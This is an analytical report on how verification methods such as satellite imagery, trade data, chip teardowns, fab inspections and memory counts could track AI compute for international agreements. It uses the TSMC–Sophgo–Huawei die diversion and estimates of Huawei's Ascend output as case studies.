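# What Verification Methods Can and Cannot See in the AI Supply Chain

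## The supply chain, the methods, and what it means to observe a stage

Verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement keep it. States have signed no treaty that caps AI development, but researchers have drafted several, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for verifying and enforcing one. Whether a state would sign depends a good deal on what it could find out about the others. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) uses "verifiability" to mean how far the states in an agreement can tell whether the others are complying. A state that limits its development while a rival secretly continues may fall behind, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) argues that states may refuse limits for that reason alone.

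A trained AI model is a file that people can copy and hide, and nobody can yet inspect its inner workings well enough to prove to an outsider what it will do. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives the main reasons for monitoring computing power instead: advanced AI needs a great deal of it, the machines are bulky enough to detect, outsiders can measure them, and few companies make them. Most proposals would therefore track the hardware, from the factory to the training run.

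### From the lithography machine to the training run

The chain starts with lithography machines, which use light to print a chip's circuit patterns on a silicon wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, has built a commercial EUV machine, as Low, Turner and Dean note in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (2026). Each EUV machine contains more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. ASML recorded sales of 48 EUV machines in 2025 and 44 in 2024, according to the *Financial performance* section of its 2025 annual report, so anyone tracking the machines would have a short list.

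ASML's monopoly on EUV machines has limits. Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, has unveiled a prototype of one component, the light source, and promises a commercial version in three to five years. Experts doubt that China can develop a viable machine within the next decade (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*), and Low and colleagues would start any forecast from the late 2030s. Older equipment is the more immediate problem. ASML also sold 279 deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines in 2025, and chipmakers can still produce AI processors with the best of these, at greater cost.

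Chipmakers run the machines in fabrication plants, or fabs, and cut the finished wafers into dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

Besides dies, an AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the dies and feeds them data. Three companies dominate HBM production. SK Hynix had an estimated 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%*. Advanced packaging then joins the dies and memory into one accelerator. TSMC leads in packaging too, with a process called CoWoS that sets the pieces side by side on a thin silicon wiring layer, as the research organisation Epoch AI explains in *Introducing the AI Chip Components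 Explorer* (2026).

Counting stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a good way to estimate the number of AI chips, and both memory and packaging are more informative about AI than wafers are. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging, measured by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. Much of the remaining supply of those dies went into phones, personal computers and networking equipment, which makes wafer counts a poor guide to the number of AI chips.

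After packaging, the number of parties involved grows quickly. An accelerator is small enough to carry by hand, travels as ordinary freight and can pass through several owners. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them.

Most of these chips end up in data centers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes them as warehouses of specialized chips that use as much power as small cities, and the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years. Nobody has a complete list of data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers of all kinds above 10 megawatts (MW), roughly the draw of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The estimate is probably too low because it omits many corporate and Chinese sites.

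Power reaches a data center through transmission lines and a substation, or from turbines on the site. Operators sometimes generate their own power to open sooner, but nearly all eventually connect to the grid. Utilities, grid operators and local permit offices therefore hold records about a site that are outside its owner's control.

Training is the last stage, and it has no distinct physical form. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use of computing as thousands of AI chips running for several months, which few companies can afford. But the same data center may be used for experiments, training or answering users' requests, and it looks the same from outside whichever it is used for.

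### The methods

Satellite imagery is the most familiar way to observe the supply chain. Commercial satellites can resolve objects less than a meter across, and infrared sensors detect waste heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* names three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and a nearby substation. A related method is energy monitoring, in which an analyst uses the amount of electricity a site receives to estimate how much computing it could be doing.

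Trade data are customs records of what crosses a border. Analysts look for a region that imports more AI chips than its known data centers could need. Banks' reports of unusual purchases can serve the same purpose.

Firms produce company filings and permits for reasons other than verification. An American data center normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application often lists the address, the owner and the number of buildings planned. These documents go out of date, and many governments do not publish them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares announcements and permits with conditions on the ground at two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, and finds enough inconsistency that an analyst should not rely on them alone.

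In a teardown, engineers take a finished product apart to identify who made its components and by what process. They need only one specimen, but they cannot learn from it how many more exist.

During an on-site inspection of a data center, inspectors could match the identifiers on chips against a declared inventory and read the chips' activity logs. At a fab, they could count the lithography machines to work out an upper limit on the plant's output. Inspectors might visit on a schedule, stay permanently, or arrive at short notice when another party suspects a violation, which is called a challenge inspection.

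On-chip mechanisms are hardware or firmware that report or restrict where a chip is or what it does, often through an attestation, which is a cryptographically signed statement. Nvidia's Lite Hash Rate graphics cards, which have been on sale for years, have a similar mechanism that could detect when their owner was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Baker and colleagues also propose devices outside the chip, such as taps on the network cables between chips and sensors that record power use. Engineers could fit some of these devices to chips already in service.

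Human sources include whistleblowers, employees who talk to inspectors, and intelligence agency informants. They can reach any stage and require no new technology. Their effectiveness is hard to predict because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

### Five questions

Observing a stage of the chain means answering some or all of five questions: whether the thing exists, where it is, how much of it there is, who owns it, and what it is used for.

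The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *Summary* (2026) divides the task differently, into three questions: where the chips are, how people use them, and what the resulting AIs can do. Who owns the chips should be a separate question, because an agreement has to hold somebody responsible, and a chip can be in one country, belong to a company from another, and do work for a customer in a third. Testing a finished model is the main way to learn what it can do, and the supply chain offers a rough clue at best.

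Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide, in an overhead image of one building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. Its statistical model used those measurements to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. This evidence establishes existence and location, and it gives a good idea of quantity. But observing the fans doesn't show who owns the chips inside, or whether those chips are training a new model or answering search queries.

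A data center's architecture sometimes helps identify its operator. Epoch AI identified a new Amazon data center in Madison County, Mississippi, by comparing its buildings with those at an Amazon site in Indiana. But the operator often isn't the company using the chips. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent capacity from Oracle, Amazon and others, and the terms for any one site are often secret.

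Estimating quantity is also harder than the Omaha example suggests. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, Epoch's analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

Sales records have the opposite weakness, since they can identify who owns chips without establishing where the chips are. Epoch used them to identify the owners of more than three quarters of the world's frontier AI chips, but its database of sites covers only an estimated 46% of deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

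### How much consent a method needs

Methods also differ in what they require from the suspected state. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods into three levels of access and suggests how a determined violator might evade each one.

| Level | What it requires | Methods | Possible evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| National technical means | No consent | Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence | Underground halls, waste heat pumped into a large body of water, shell companies, locally made or older chips |
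| Access-dependent methods | Permission to enter | Inspections of data centers, fabs and AI developers | Concealed hardware, doctored logs, work moved to an organization not registered as an AI developer |
| Hardware-dependent methods | Rules that chip manufacturers follow | Chip location tracking, chip-based reporting | Modified chips or firmware, false location signals |

Teardowns, filings and permits are not among the ten. They fit best in the top row, since anyone can read a public document and a teardown needs only a specimen that someone has bought. But the methods in that row vary in how little they depend on consent. A government can stop publishing permits or withhold its grid data, in which case a rival has to steal the data. Satellites are almost the only item in the row that a state can keep using whatever the other side does, and the other side can still build underground.

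The hardware-dependent methods face a different problem because millions of chips already in use have no reporting mechanism. A regime would have to retrofit these chips, phase them out or monitor them by other means.

Researchers disagree about how much the consent-free methods are worth. Wasil and colleagues consider them a valuable starting point. Baker and colleagues count satellite images and open-source information among the "less robust" supplements to their six layers of verification, which consist of on-chip features, the two kinds of external device, and three kinds of human source. Much of the disagreement arises because the two groups want to answer different questions. Wasil and colleagues are partly looking for unauthorized data centers, which satellite images can reveal. Baker and colleagues want to establish which models, data and code a cluster of chips has processed, and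 satellite images cannot show that.

### Declared and undeclared

Most verification schemes would begin with each party declaring its fabs, data centers and chips, which the other parties would then check. This task is bounded because the declaration gives inspectors a place to visit and a number to compare with their own count. A mismatch is itself evidence, and a refusal to let inspectors in would be some evidence too. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors already apply a similar presumption when they are refused access.

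Showing that nothing undeclared exists is much harder, because the inspectors have no address to go to. They have to rule out every place where a data center could be. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, notes that aluminum smelters draw about as much power as large data centers, so verifiers might have to visit all of them to make sure that nobody has secretly converted one. If the search finds nothing, the state may be honest, or it may have hidden a data center well.

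Lower size thresholds mean more sites to search. Pilz and Heim estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centers exceed 0.1 MW, compared with 335 to 1,325 that exceed 10 MW. A 0.1 MW data center uses no more electricity than a mid-size commercial customer, of which there are millions. Koopmanschap and Barten split enforcement into keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden capacity. They conclude that the search for hidden capacity fails first as the compute threshold falls.

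Verifiers can partly get around this because only a few suppliers make the world's chips. If verifiers know how many chips those suppliers have produced, they can subtract the ones they can account for, and the remainder is the most that anyone could be hiding. On the figures above, the remainder is 4.5 million chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would reduce it to roughly a million, but a million H100s would still fill a hundred data centers of 10 MW each. The subtraction also depends entirely on knowing how many chips were produced, and a state that makes its own chips could easily keep that number secret.

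## Fabrication: TSMC dies in Huawei's processors

Production records can be misleading even at TSMC, which has strong commercial reasons to keep accurate ones. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made millions of AI processor dies that apparently ended up with Huawei, a Chinese technology company that the US government had forbidden it to supply. The deliveries were discovered only when TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart one of Huawei's processors.

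### How the dies reached Huawei

Huawei designs the Ascend series of accelerators, China's best-known alternative to Nvidia's chips. The US government put Huawei on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, in 2019. In 2020 it also blocked the company from getting chips that depend on American technology or software (Fortune, 2024). TSMC's fabs in Taiwan use American equipment, so the ban covered the chips they made. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and says it has supplied nothing to Huawei since mid-September 2020.

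Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, was not on the blacklist. According to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026) to the US Commerce Department, Sophgo ordered roughly $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC as if for its own products, then diverted them to Huawei. The committee takes the dollar figure from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

In October 2024 TechInsights reported finding a TSMC die inside an Ascend 910B. The die matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, according to anonymous sources cited in Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips of the 7-nanometer generation or newer to China, and in January 2025 it added Sophgo to the Entity List.

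Sophgo denies any business relationship with Huawei. In heise's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*, the company says it gave TSMC evidence that "Sophgo has nothing to do with the Huawei investigation". Huawei denied ever bringing the 910B to market. The main public evidence against Sophgo is the match between the two dies, and the account of that match comes from unnamed officials or insiders.

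TechInsights (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had finished its first analyses of the 910C, a later processor that combines two of these dies. In October it reported that multiple samples contained dies made by TSMC and memory made by Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo about a year earlier, so Huawei was probably using stockpiled dies.

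The Commerce Department's investigation of TSMC still appears to be open. Export rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions. In April 2025, people familiar with the case said the penalty could reach $1 billion or more, which is consistent with the $500 million figure for the wafers. The department normally sends a company a proposed charging letter and gives it 30 days to reply, but as of that month it had taken no public action. On August 6, 2026, the House committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, still called the penalty "potential".

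### Why the other methods missed it

Satellite images of TSMC's fabs would not have shown that Sophgo was lying, because its wafers went through the same buildings and machines as every other customer's.

TSMC's financial reports were no more useful for spotting Sophgo's orders, which made up about 0.3% of TSMC's roughly $160 billion in revenue across 2023 and 2024. Accounting rules generally require companies to report separately only on customers that account for at least 10% of revenue. Comparing Sophgo's purchases with its sales would have been a more promising check, since a small designer that receives half a billion dollars' worth of wafers should have many chips on the market. But Sophgo is a private company, and TSMC was in a much better position than an outside analyst to ask for those figures.

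Customs records would have shown a reputable manufacturer shipping goods to a customer that was not on any blacklist. The shipments may have been illegal even without Huawei's involvement. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told Reuters that the die was plainly for AI and that TSMC should not have made it for any company headquartered in China. But a customs officer sees only the classification on the form, which is only as accurate as the designer's description of the chip.

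### What engineers can learn from a teardown

Engineers begin a teardown by X-raying the processor or removing its lid, which shows how many dies it contains and how they fit together. They separate the dies and photograph them under a microscope. Some carry a logo, a part number or a year. The engineers then cut through a die and use an electron microscope to measure its smallest features, such as the distance between neighboring transistors, the spacing of the finest wires and the size of a memory cell.

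These measurements identify the manufacturer. "7 nanometers" names a generation of processes, not the size of any part, and each chipmaker reaches that generation with its own dimensions and materials. An engineer with records of earlier teardowns can therefore tell a 7-nanometer die by TSMC from one by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. The evidence is very hard to fake, because even a company that grinds the logo off a die cannot change the spacing of its billions of transistors.

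TechInsights used the same method to follow SMIC's progress. In December 2025 it reported on the Kirin 9030, the main processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max phone, and concluded that SMIC had made it with a new process called N+3. The process packed transistors more densely than SMIC's 7-nanometer process, but less densely than the 5-nanometer processes of TSMC and Samsung. SMIC cannot buy EUV machines, so the chip was good evidence that the company could still advance with older equipment. TechInsights could not tell from the phone how many wafers SMIC was producing with the process, or what share of the dies worked.

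It is harder to establish when a die was made than who made it. A year on the die usually refers to the design, and a code on the package usually gives the date of packaging, which may be long after the fab finished the die. The date matters in Huawei's case because, as Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* explains, TSMC legally made dies for the original Ascend 910 until September 2020. A TSMC die in a Huawei product is therefore not in itself proof of a violation. Investigators also needed to match the die to Sophgo's order, which they could do only with help from someone who knew what TSMC had been making.

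Physically examining a chip gives better evidence of who made it than informed guesswork does. Tom's Hardware stated that SMIC made the dies for the 910C and that the processor had nothing to do with TSMC, but TechInsights' October 2025 findings contradicted this for the samples it opened.

Opening more samples gives a better estimate of the share of 910Cs that contain TSMC dies. If that share is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen samples all contain them is *p* to the power *n*. If engineers opened ten and found TSMC dies in every one, they could be fairly confident that most 910Cs use them, because that result would occur less than 5% of the time if the true share were below 74%. This assumes random sampling, but a research firm has to take whatever processors it can get. The calculation is the same whether Huawei has built a thousand 910Cs or a million, so it cannot show how many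 there are.

Estimates of the total come from other sources, and they differ. Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them. Heim estimated nearly 3 million. At two dies per processor, these estimates imply about 1.0 to 1.5 million 910Cs, before packaging losses. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, puts the 910C's performance at 60% of an H100's, so the difference between the estimates is equivalent to up to about 300,000 H100s, also before packaging losses. TSMC must know how many dies it shipped to Sophgo, but it has little reason to publish the number during an investigation.

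### What monitoring at the fab would add

TSMC made the dies even though it had the design. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control office, explains how this can happen in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a regulation known as the foundry rule. A customer's contract may forbid the fab to analyze the design file, and performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. Under earlier guidance, fabs were supposed to be suspicious of products with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, but chips with fewer transistors can also exceed the legal performance limit. A customer could order a die just under the transistor threshold and have another company package it into something more powerful.

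The foundry rule replaces a property that fabs find hard to check with two easier ones. A fab always knows which process it used and can confirm the number of transistors with the packaging company. The rule presumes that any logic chip from a process of 16 nanometers or below is a restricted AI chip unless a designer or packaging company vetted by the US government vouches for it. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, co-written by former TSMC lawyer Fang-Wei Lin, puts the new transistor limits at about 30 to 40 billion, depending on the year and whether the chip has high-bandwidth memory.

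To check its customers, the fab fills in a form for designers that the government has not yet vetted. The form covers whether the company is genuine, whether it appears on a blacklist, whether a freight forwarder is listed as the final destination, and whether anyone seems to be paying too much. Every quarter the fab reports the designer's name, the products and the quantity sold. The fab might have caught Sophgo with such a form, but a well-prepared front company would have plausible answers ready.

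These exemptions also leave an obvious route for the next front company. A designer with headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries, and no Chinese parent, can use the easier procedure before the government has vetted it. These designers had until April 2026 to apply for vetting, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the deadline to December 31. Those that apply keep their access for up to 180 days afterward.

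The US government has largely abandoned design checks for Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule of November 19, 2026, that narrows the ways a fab can show that a chip is not restricted. Until then, TSMC could examine certain Chinese designs itself and decide that the controls did not cover them, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). One source said that some Chinese AI chip designers had kept access to TSMC's 7-nanometer process up to that date, two years after the Huawei teardown, although Reuters could not verify the arrangements. TSMC has now told staff to halt the affected orders at 16 nanometers and below unless the customer has a US license.

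TSMC's new instructions also call for closer checks on customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, including for orders that come through subsidiaries abroad. Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026) reports that two US senators had asked in June for tighter rules on such subsidiaries.

This is a discouraging precedent for verifying chip designs at the fab. But an international agreement could give inspectors powers that TSMC lacked, such as the right to read design files regardless of the customer's contract and to follow the dies to the packaging plant.

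Treaty inspectors would also need to record every wafer that enters production and the design printed on it. The foundry rule's quarterly reports leave out designers that the government has already approved, such as Nvidia, AMD and Google's parent company Alphabet, so even a complete set of reports would omit most of the world's AI chips. A standard wafer is 300 millimeters across and holds about 60 to 80 of the large dies used in AI processors, so Sophgo's 2 to 3 million dies represent at least 25,000 to 50,000 wafers.

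A count like this would have been useful even though Sophgo was lying. If the agreement limited the number of AI dies a fab could make, inspectors who recognized the design would have included these dies in the total, whoever the customer claimed to be. They would still have attributed the dies to the wrong owner. They would also have to track rejected dies, since a fab could overstate its defect rate and sell working dies it had reported as scrap.

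*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests monitoring fabs as one possible starting point for locating chips, then tracking them with cameras or on-chip mechanisms. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be more reliable than searching for secret data centers. They think interviews and whistleblower programs could also help check claims about chip production. All of this requires the host government to let inspectors in, and TSMC's cooperation with American rules is a poor guide to how SMIC would treat foreign inspectors.

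### Tracking the machines

Inspectors can check a fab's declared output against the capacity of its lithography machines. A chip has dozens of patterned layers, and each requires at least one pass through a lithography machine. A DUV machine that exposes 250 wafers an hour and runs for 7,000 hours a year makes 1.75 million exposures. If a 7-nanometer process takes 35 exposures per wafer on machines of this type, one machine can process 50,000 wafers a year. That is 3 to 4 million large dies before subtracting defective ones, or about as many as TSMC made for Sophgo.

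A real fab spreads the work over several machines and needs many other kinds of equipment. But the arithmetic shows that missing even a few machines would matter. A register accurate to within 5% might be good enough for trade statistics, but it could leave more than a dozen of the 279 DUV machines that ASML sold in 2025 unaccounted for. Only some of these machines can make advanced chips, and ASML's engineers install and service those, so a careful register should be much more accurate.

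Experience with other chipmaking equipment is less reassuring. The American manufacturer Applied Materials agreed in February 2026 to pay more than $252 million over 56 unlawful re-exports of equipment to SMIC, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). The equipment was worth about $126 million. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026) notes that the company's Korean subsidiary was also a party to the settlement. SMIC itself was on the Entity List, so nobody had to uncover a front company to identify the buyer. Export licensing checks paperwork, but a treaty would need to establish where each machine is by matching serial numbers on the fab floor, and to do so again after every sale or move.

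### Could a state hide an advanced fab?

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a covert fab cannot produce frontier AI chips today, and probably won't be able to for some years, because such a fab is too large and complex to build in secret. They don't work through a case, but the claim is very likely right for chips that depend on EUV machines, such as Nvidia's newest. A secret fab would need several of the few dozen EUV machines that ASML sells each year, plus spare parts and engineers to keep them running, and China is unlikely to have a viable machine of its own within a decade. The fab would also need a building that costs billions of dollars, a large power supply and thousands of employees.

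The argument is weaker for chips that are good enough but not the most advanced. Huawei's processors use 7-nanometer dies, which SMIC can make without EUV machines, using DUV equipment China already has. A fab for these dies would still be a huge building, but its owner would only need to disguise its purpose or who controlled it, not hide the building itself. In 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, warned its members that Huawei was building fabs under other companies' names, at sites that satellites could have photographed.

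Koopmanschap and Barten accept that secret fabs become more feasible as the compute threshold falls and less advanced chips are enough for a violation, but they argue that a fab would still be larger and easier to find than a hidden data center at the same threshold. That seems correct for a secret fab, but a state could also make undeclared AI dies in a known fab, on declared machines, between batches of phone processors. Counting the machines would not expose this, because total output would stay within the limit. The largest AI chip designers take only about 12% of advanced logic dies, so fabs could double that supply by switching roughly one in seven of the other dies to AI designs. The extra dies would be of little use without additional memory and packaging.

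## Packaging and memory: counting Huawei's Ascend output

Huawei publishes a roadmap for its Ascend accelerators but not how many it makes, so outsiders estimate output from the supply of parts. The scarcest part is the best one to count because it limits how many accelerators Huawei can make. That part has been high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) note in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, written for SemiAnalysis, that during trade talks China asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM, but not those on lithography tools or access to TSMC. Prices are further evidence of a shortage. Huawei raised the quoted price of one accelerator, the Ascend 950DT, by 20% to 50% in two months as memory costs soared, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026).

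### The calculation

To make one Ascend 910C, a packaging plant joins two processor dies and eight stacks of HBM. Annual output is the smallest of three numbers, multiplied by the share of finished packages that work:

output = packaging yield × min(good dies ÷ 2, HBM stacks ÷ 8, packaging capacity)

Published figures allow a rough estimate of 2026 output, assuming that Huawei makes only 910Cs and uses only Chinese parts. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025) reports that industry sources told CSIS that SMIC could process 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometers and that about 20% of the dies worked. At about 80 dies per wafer, a year's production would be 19.2 million dies, of which 3.8 million would work, enough for 1.9 million accelerators at two dies each.

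Memory is much scarcer. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, to make about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026, enough for 250,000 accelerators. If packaging plants can package that many and 80% of the packages work, Huawei ends up with 200,000 working accelerators.

Doubling SMIC's yield would not change this result, because the supply of memory would have to grow nearly eightfold before dies became the limit. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity higher, at 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and estimate that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs that year if it had enough memory.

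An error in the memory count, by contrast, directly changes the estimate of accelerator output. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) forecast that Chinese companies would make about 7 million units of HBM in 2026. At eight per accelerator and a 70% packaging yield, that is about 600,000 accelerators, three times the result above. The forecast now looks much too high, since Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November.

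### How Epoch AI reaches 1.5 million

Huawei's actual output in 2026 is probably far above 200,000, because it has other sources of memory. Epoch AI estimates each source separately and arrives at 1.5 million Ascends. Half of these are 950PRs, which do not use HBM. Another 430,000 are 910Cs with foreign HBM, which Chinese companies stockpiled before US controls took effect or smuggled in during 2025. The remaining 320,000 are 950DTs, of which 240,000 have Chinese HBM and 80,000 have smuggled HBM.

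Counting the scarcest part can fail because a manufacturer can redesign its product to do without it. Huawei seems to have done this with the 950PR, using something close to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower memory that CXMT already makes in quantity. Epoch's evidence includes a purported photograph of the chip, in which the memory sits too far from the processor dies to be HBM. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei could not make even 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They knew that slower memory was an option but thought it unsuitable for leading AI models. Inspectors who counted only HBM would miss about 380,000 of the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch expects Huawei to produce.

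Epoch's estimate of Huawei's remaining stockpile depends heavily on Huawei's share of China's memory stacks and on the packaging yield. Epoch starts with SemiAnalysis's estimate that Chinese companies had accumulated 13 million stacks by the end of 2024, and assumes that 80% of them, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. It then subtracts the stacks Huawei had already used to make 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight each. At an assumed packaging yield of 80%, these chips took 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. If Huawei received only 70% of the stacks, or if the packaging yield was 70%, the remainder is enough for only 150,000.

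Epoch also estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese manufacturers, and 11 times as much in 2028. The ratio falls mainly because SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to expand its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Epoch treats these forecasts as year-end rates and allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing an accelerator. These two assumptions cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Without them, the 2026 ratio would be closer to 18, if Nvidia's figure stayed the same.

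Few of the inputs to these estimates are measurements:

| Input | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers of the parts in some 910Cs | TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix | Measured in teardowns |
| TSMC dies that Huawei obtained | More than 2 million, or 2.9 million | Unnamed sources for the first, SemiAnalysis's estimate for the second |
| SMIC's 7-nanometer yield | About 20% | Unnamed sources |
| 950PRs in 2026 | 750,000 | Press report of Huawei's plans |
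| HBM stockpile | 13 million stacks | SemiAnalysis's estimate |
| Huawei's share of the stockpile | 80% | Assumed |
| Packaging yield | 70% or 80% | Assumed |
| Packaging capacity | Sufficient | Assumed |
| Smuggled HBM in 2026 | Enough for 80,000 950DTs | Inferred from two companies' revenue |

Epoch AI acknowledges that if packaging or dies run short before memory does, its figures for output from Chinese HBM are upper limits.

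### Why published estimates differ

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire collected several figures for Huawei's Ascend output that year and added two scenarios. Later estimates widen the range further.

| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 | |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000 to 400,000 | |
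| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000, Chinese HBM only |
| AI Frontiers | | 600,000, Chinese HBM only, all companies |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million, of which 240,000 with Chinese HBM |

The fourfold spread for 2025 is hard to explain fully. The Commerce Department's figure covered chips that China would make, so it may leave out accelerators with TSMC dies, which were a large part of Huawei's output. The record is also somewhat confused, because McGuire credits SemiAnalysis with an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 for 2025, which is close to SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026.

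The 2026 estimates differ mainly because they answer different questions. Patel and colleagues calculated how many chips Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, and Epoch's comparable figure of 240,000 is close to theirs. The agreement is partly luck, because Epoch counts 950DTs, which need four stacks each, while the earlier forecast counts 910Cs, which need eight. The estimates also aren't independent, because Epoch takes its figures for the stockpile and CXMT's expansion from SemiAnalysis, and an error in those figures would affect both estimates. Epoch's total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, but Huawei may miss that target.

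### Trade data and company accounts

The two largest HBM makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean, so Korean export statistics should be among the best public evidence about HBM. But the statistics group HBM with memory for phones under the heading "multi-chip packages". Analysts try to separate the two using the district of the factory the goods left and their destination.

Exports in this category from the districts with Samsung's plants fell 62% in January 2025, according to KED Global's *SK Hynix's HBM exports plummet, now susceptible to seasonal demand* (2025). The US had announced its HBM controls on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by December 31. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China between those dates, so one would expect a sharp drop afterward. But exports from SK Hynix's plants also fell in January, by 30%, and analysts blamed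 seasonal demand. The statistics are evidence of a rush to stockpile, but they could not have established it alone.

They are better at showing where packaging happens. Most Korean HBM goes to Taiwan, where TSMC packages it. SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May '26 Edition* (2026) reported that Korea was sending more memory to Malaysia and linked this to Intel's packaging plants there. By August, DIGITIMES was reporting that HBM shipments had shifted sharply from Taiwan to Malaysia.

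Export values are a poor guide to quantity when prices are changing fast. In April 2026, Korea's memory exports were worth 262% more than a year earlier. The weight of all its semiconductor exports fell by 11.9% over the same period, according to TrendForce's *South Korea Chip Export Volume Falls Yet Revenue Surges* (2026).

Stockpiles cause a different problem, because a country may not use memory in the year it imports it. Epoch estimates that Huawei is still putting HBM stacks bought in 2024 into 910Cs in 2026. Huawei made perhaps 800,000 Ascends in 2025, though an analyst who looked only at China's recorded HBM imports for that year would have expected very few.

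Memory can also cross a border inside another product. The US controls cover HBM sold on its own, but whether they cover a package that contains a processor depends on the processor's performance. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) describes how companies used this gap. CoAsia, Samsung's HBM distributor for Greater China, supplied memory to Faraday, a chip design company. Faraday had a packaging firm attach the memory to a cheap processor and shipped the result to China, where buyers could melt the solder and remove the HBM. Korean customs would have recorded memory going to Taiwan, just as when the memory is for Nvidia's chips, and the onward shipment would have counted as processors.

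CoAsia's revenue rose sharply just after the controls took effect. This is good evidence that CoAsia was selling much more of something, but what happened to the memory in China is inferred. Epoch AI estimates the quantity of HBM from the two companies' excess revenue by assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result "highly speculative".

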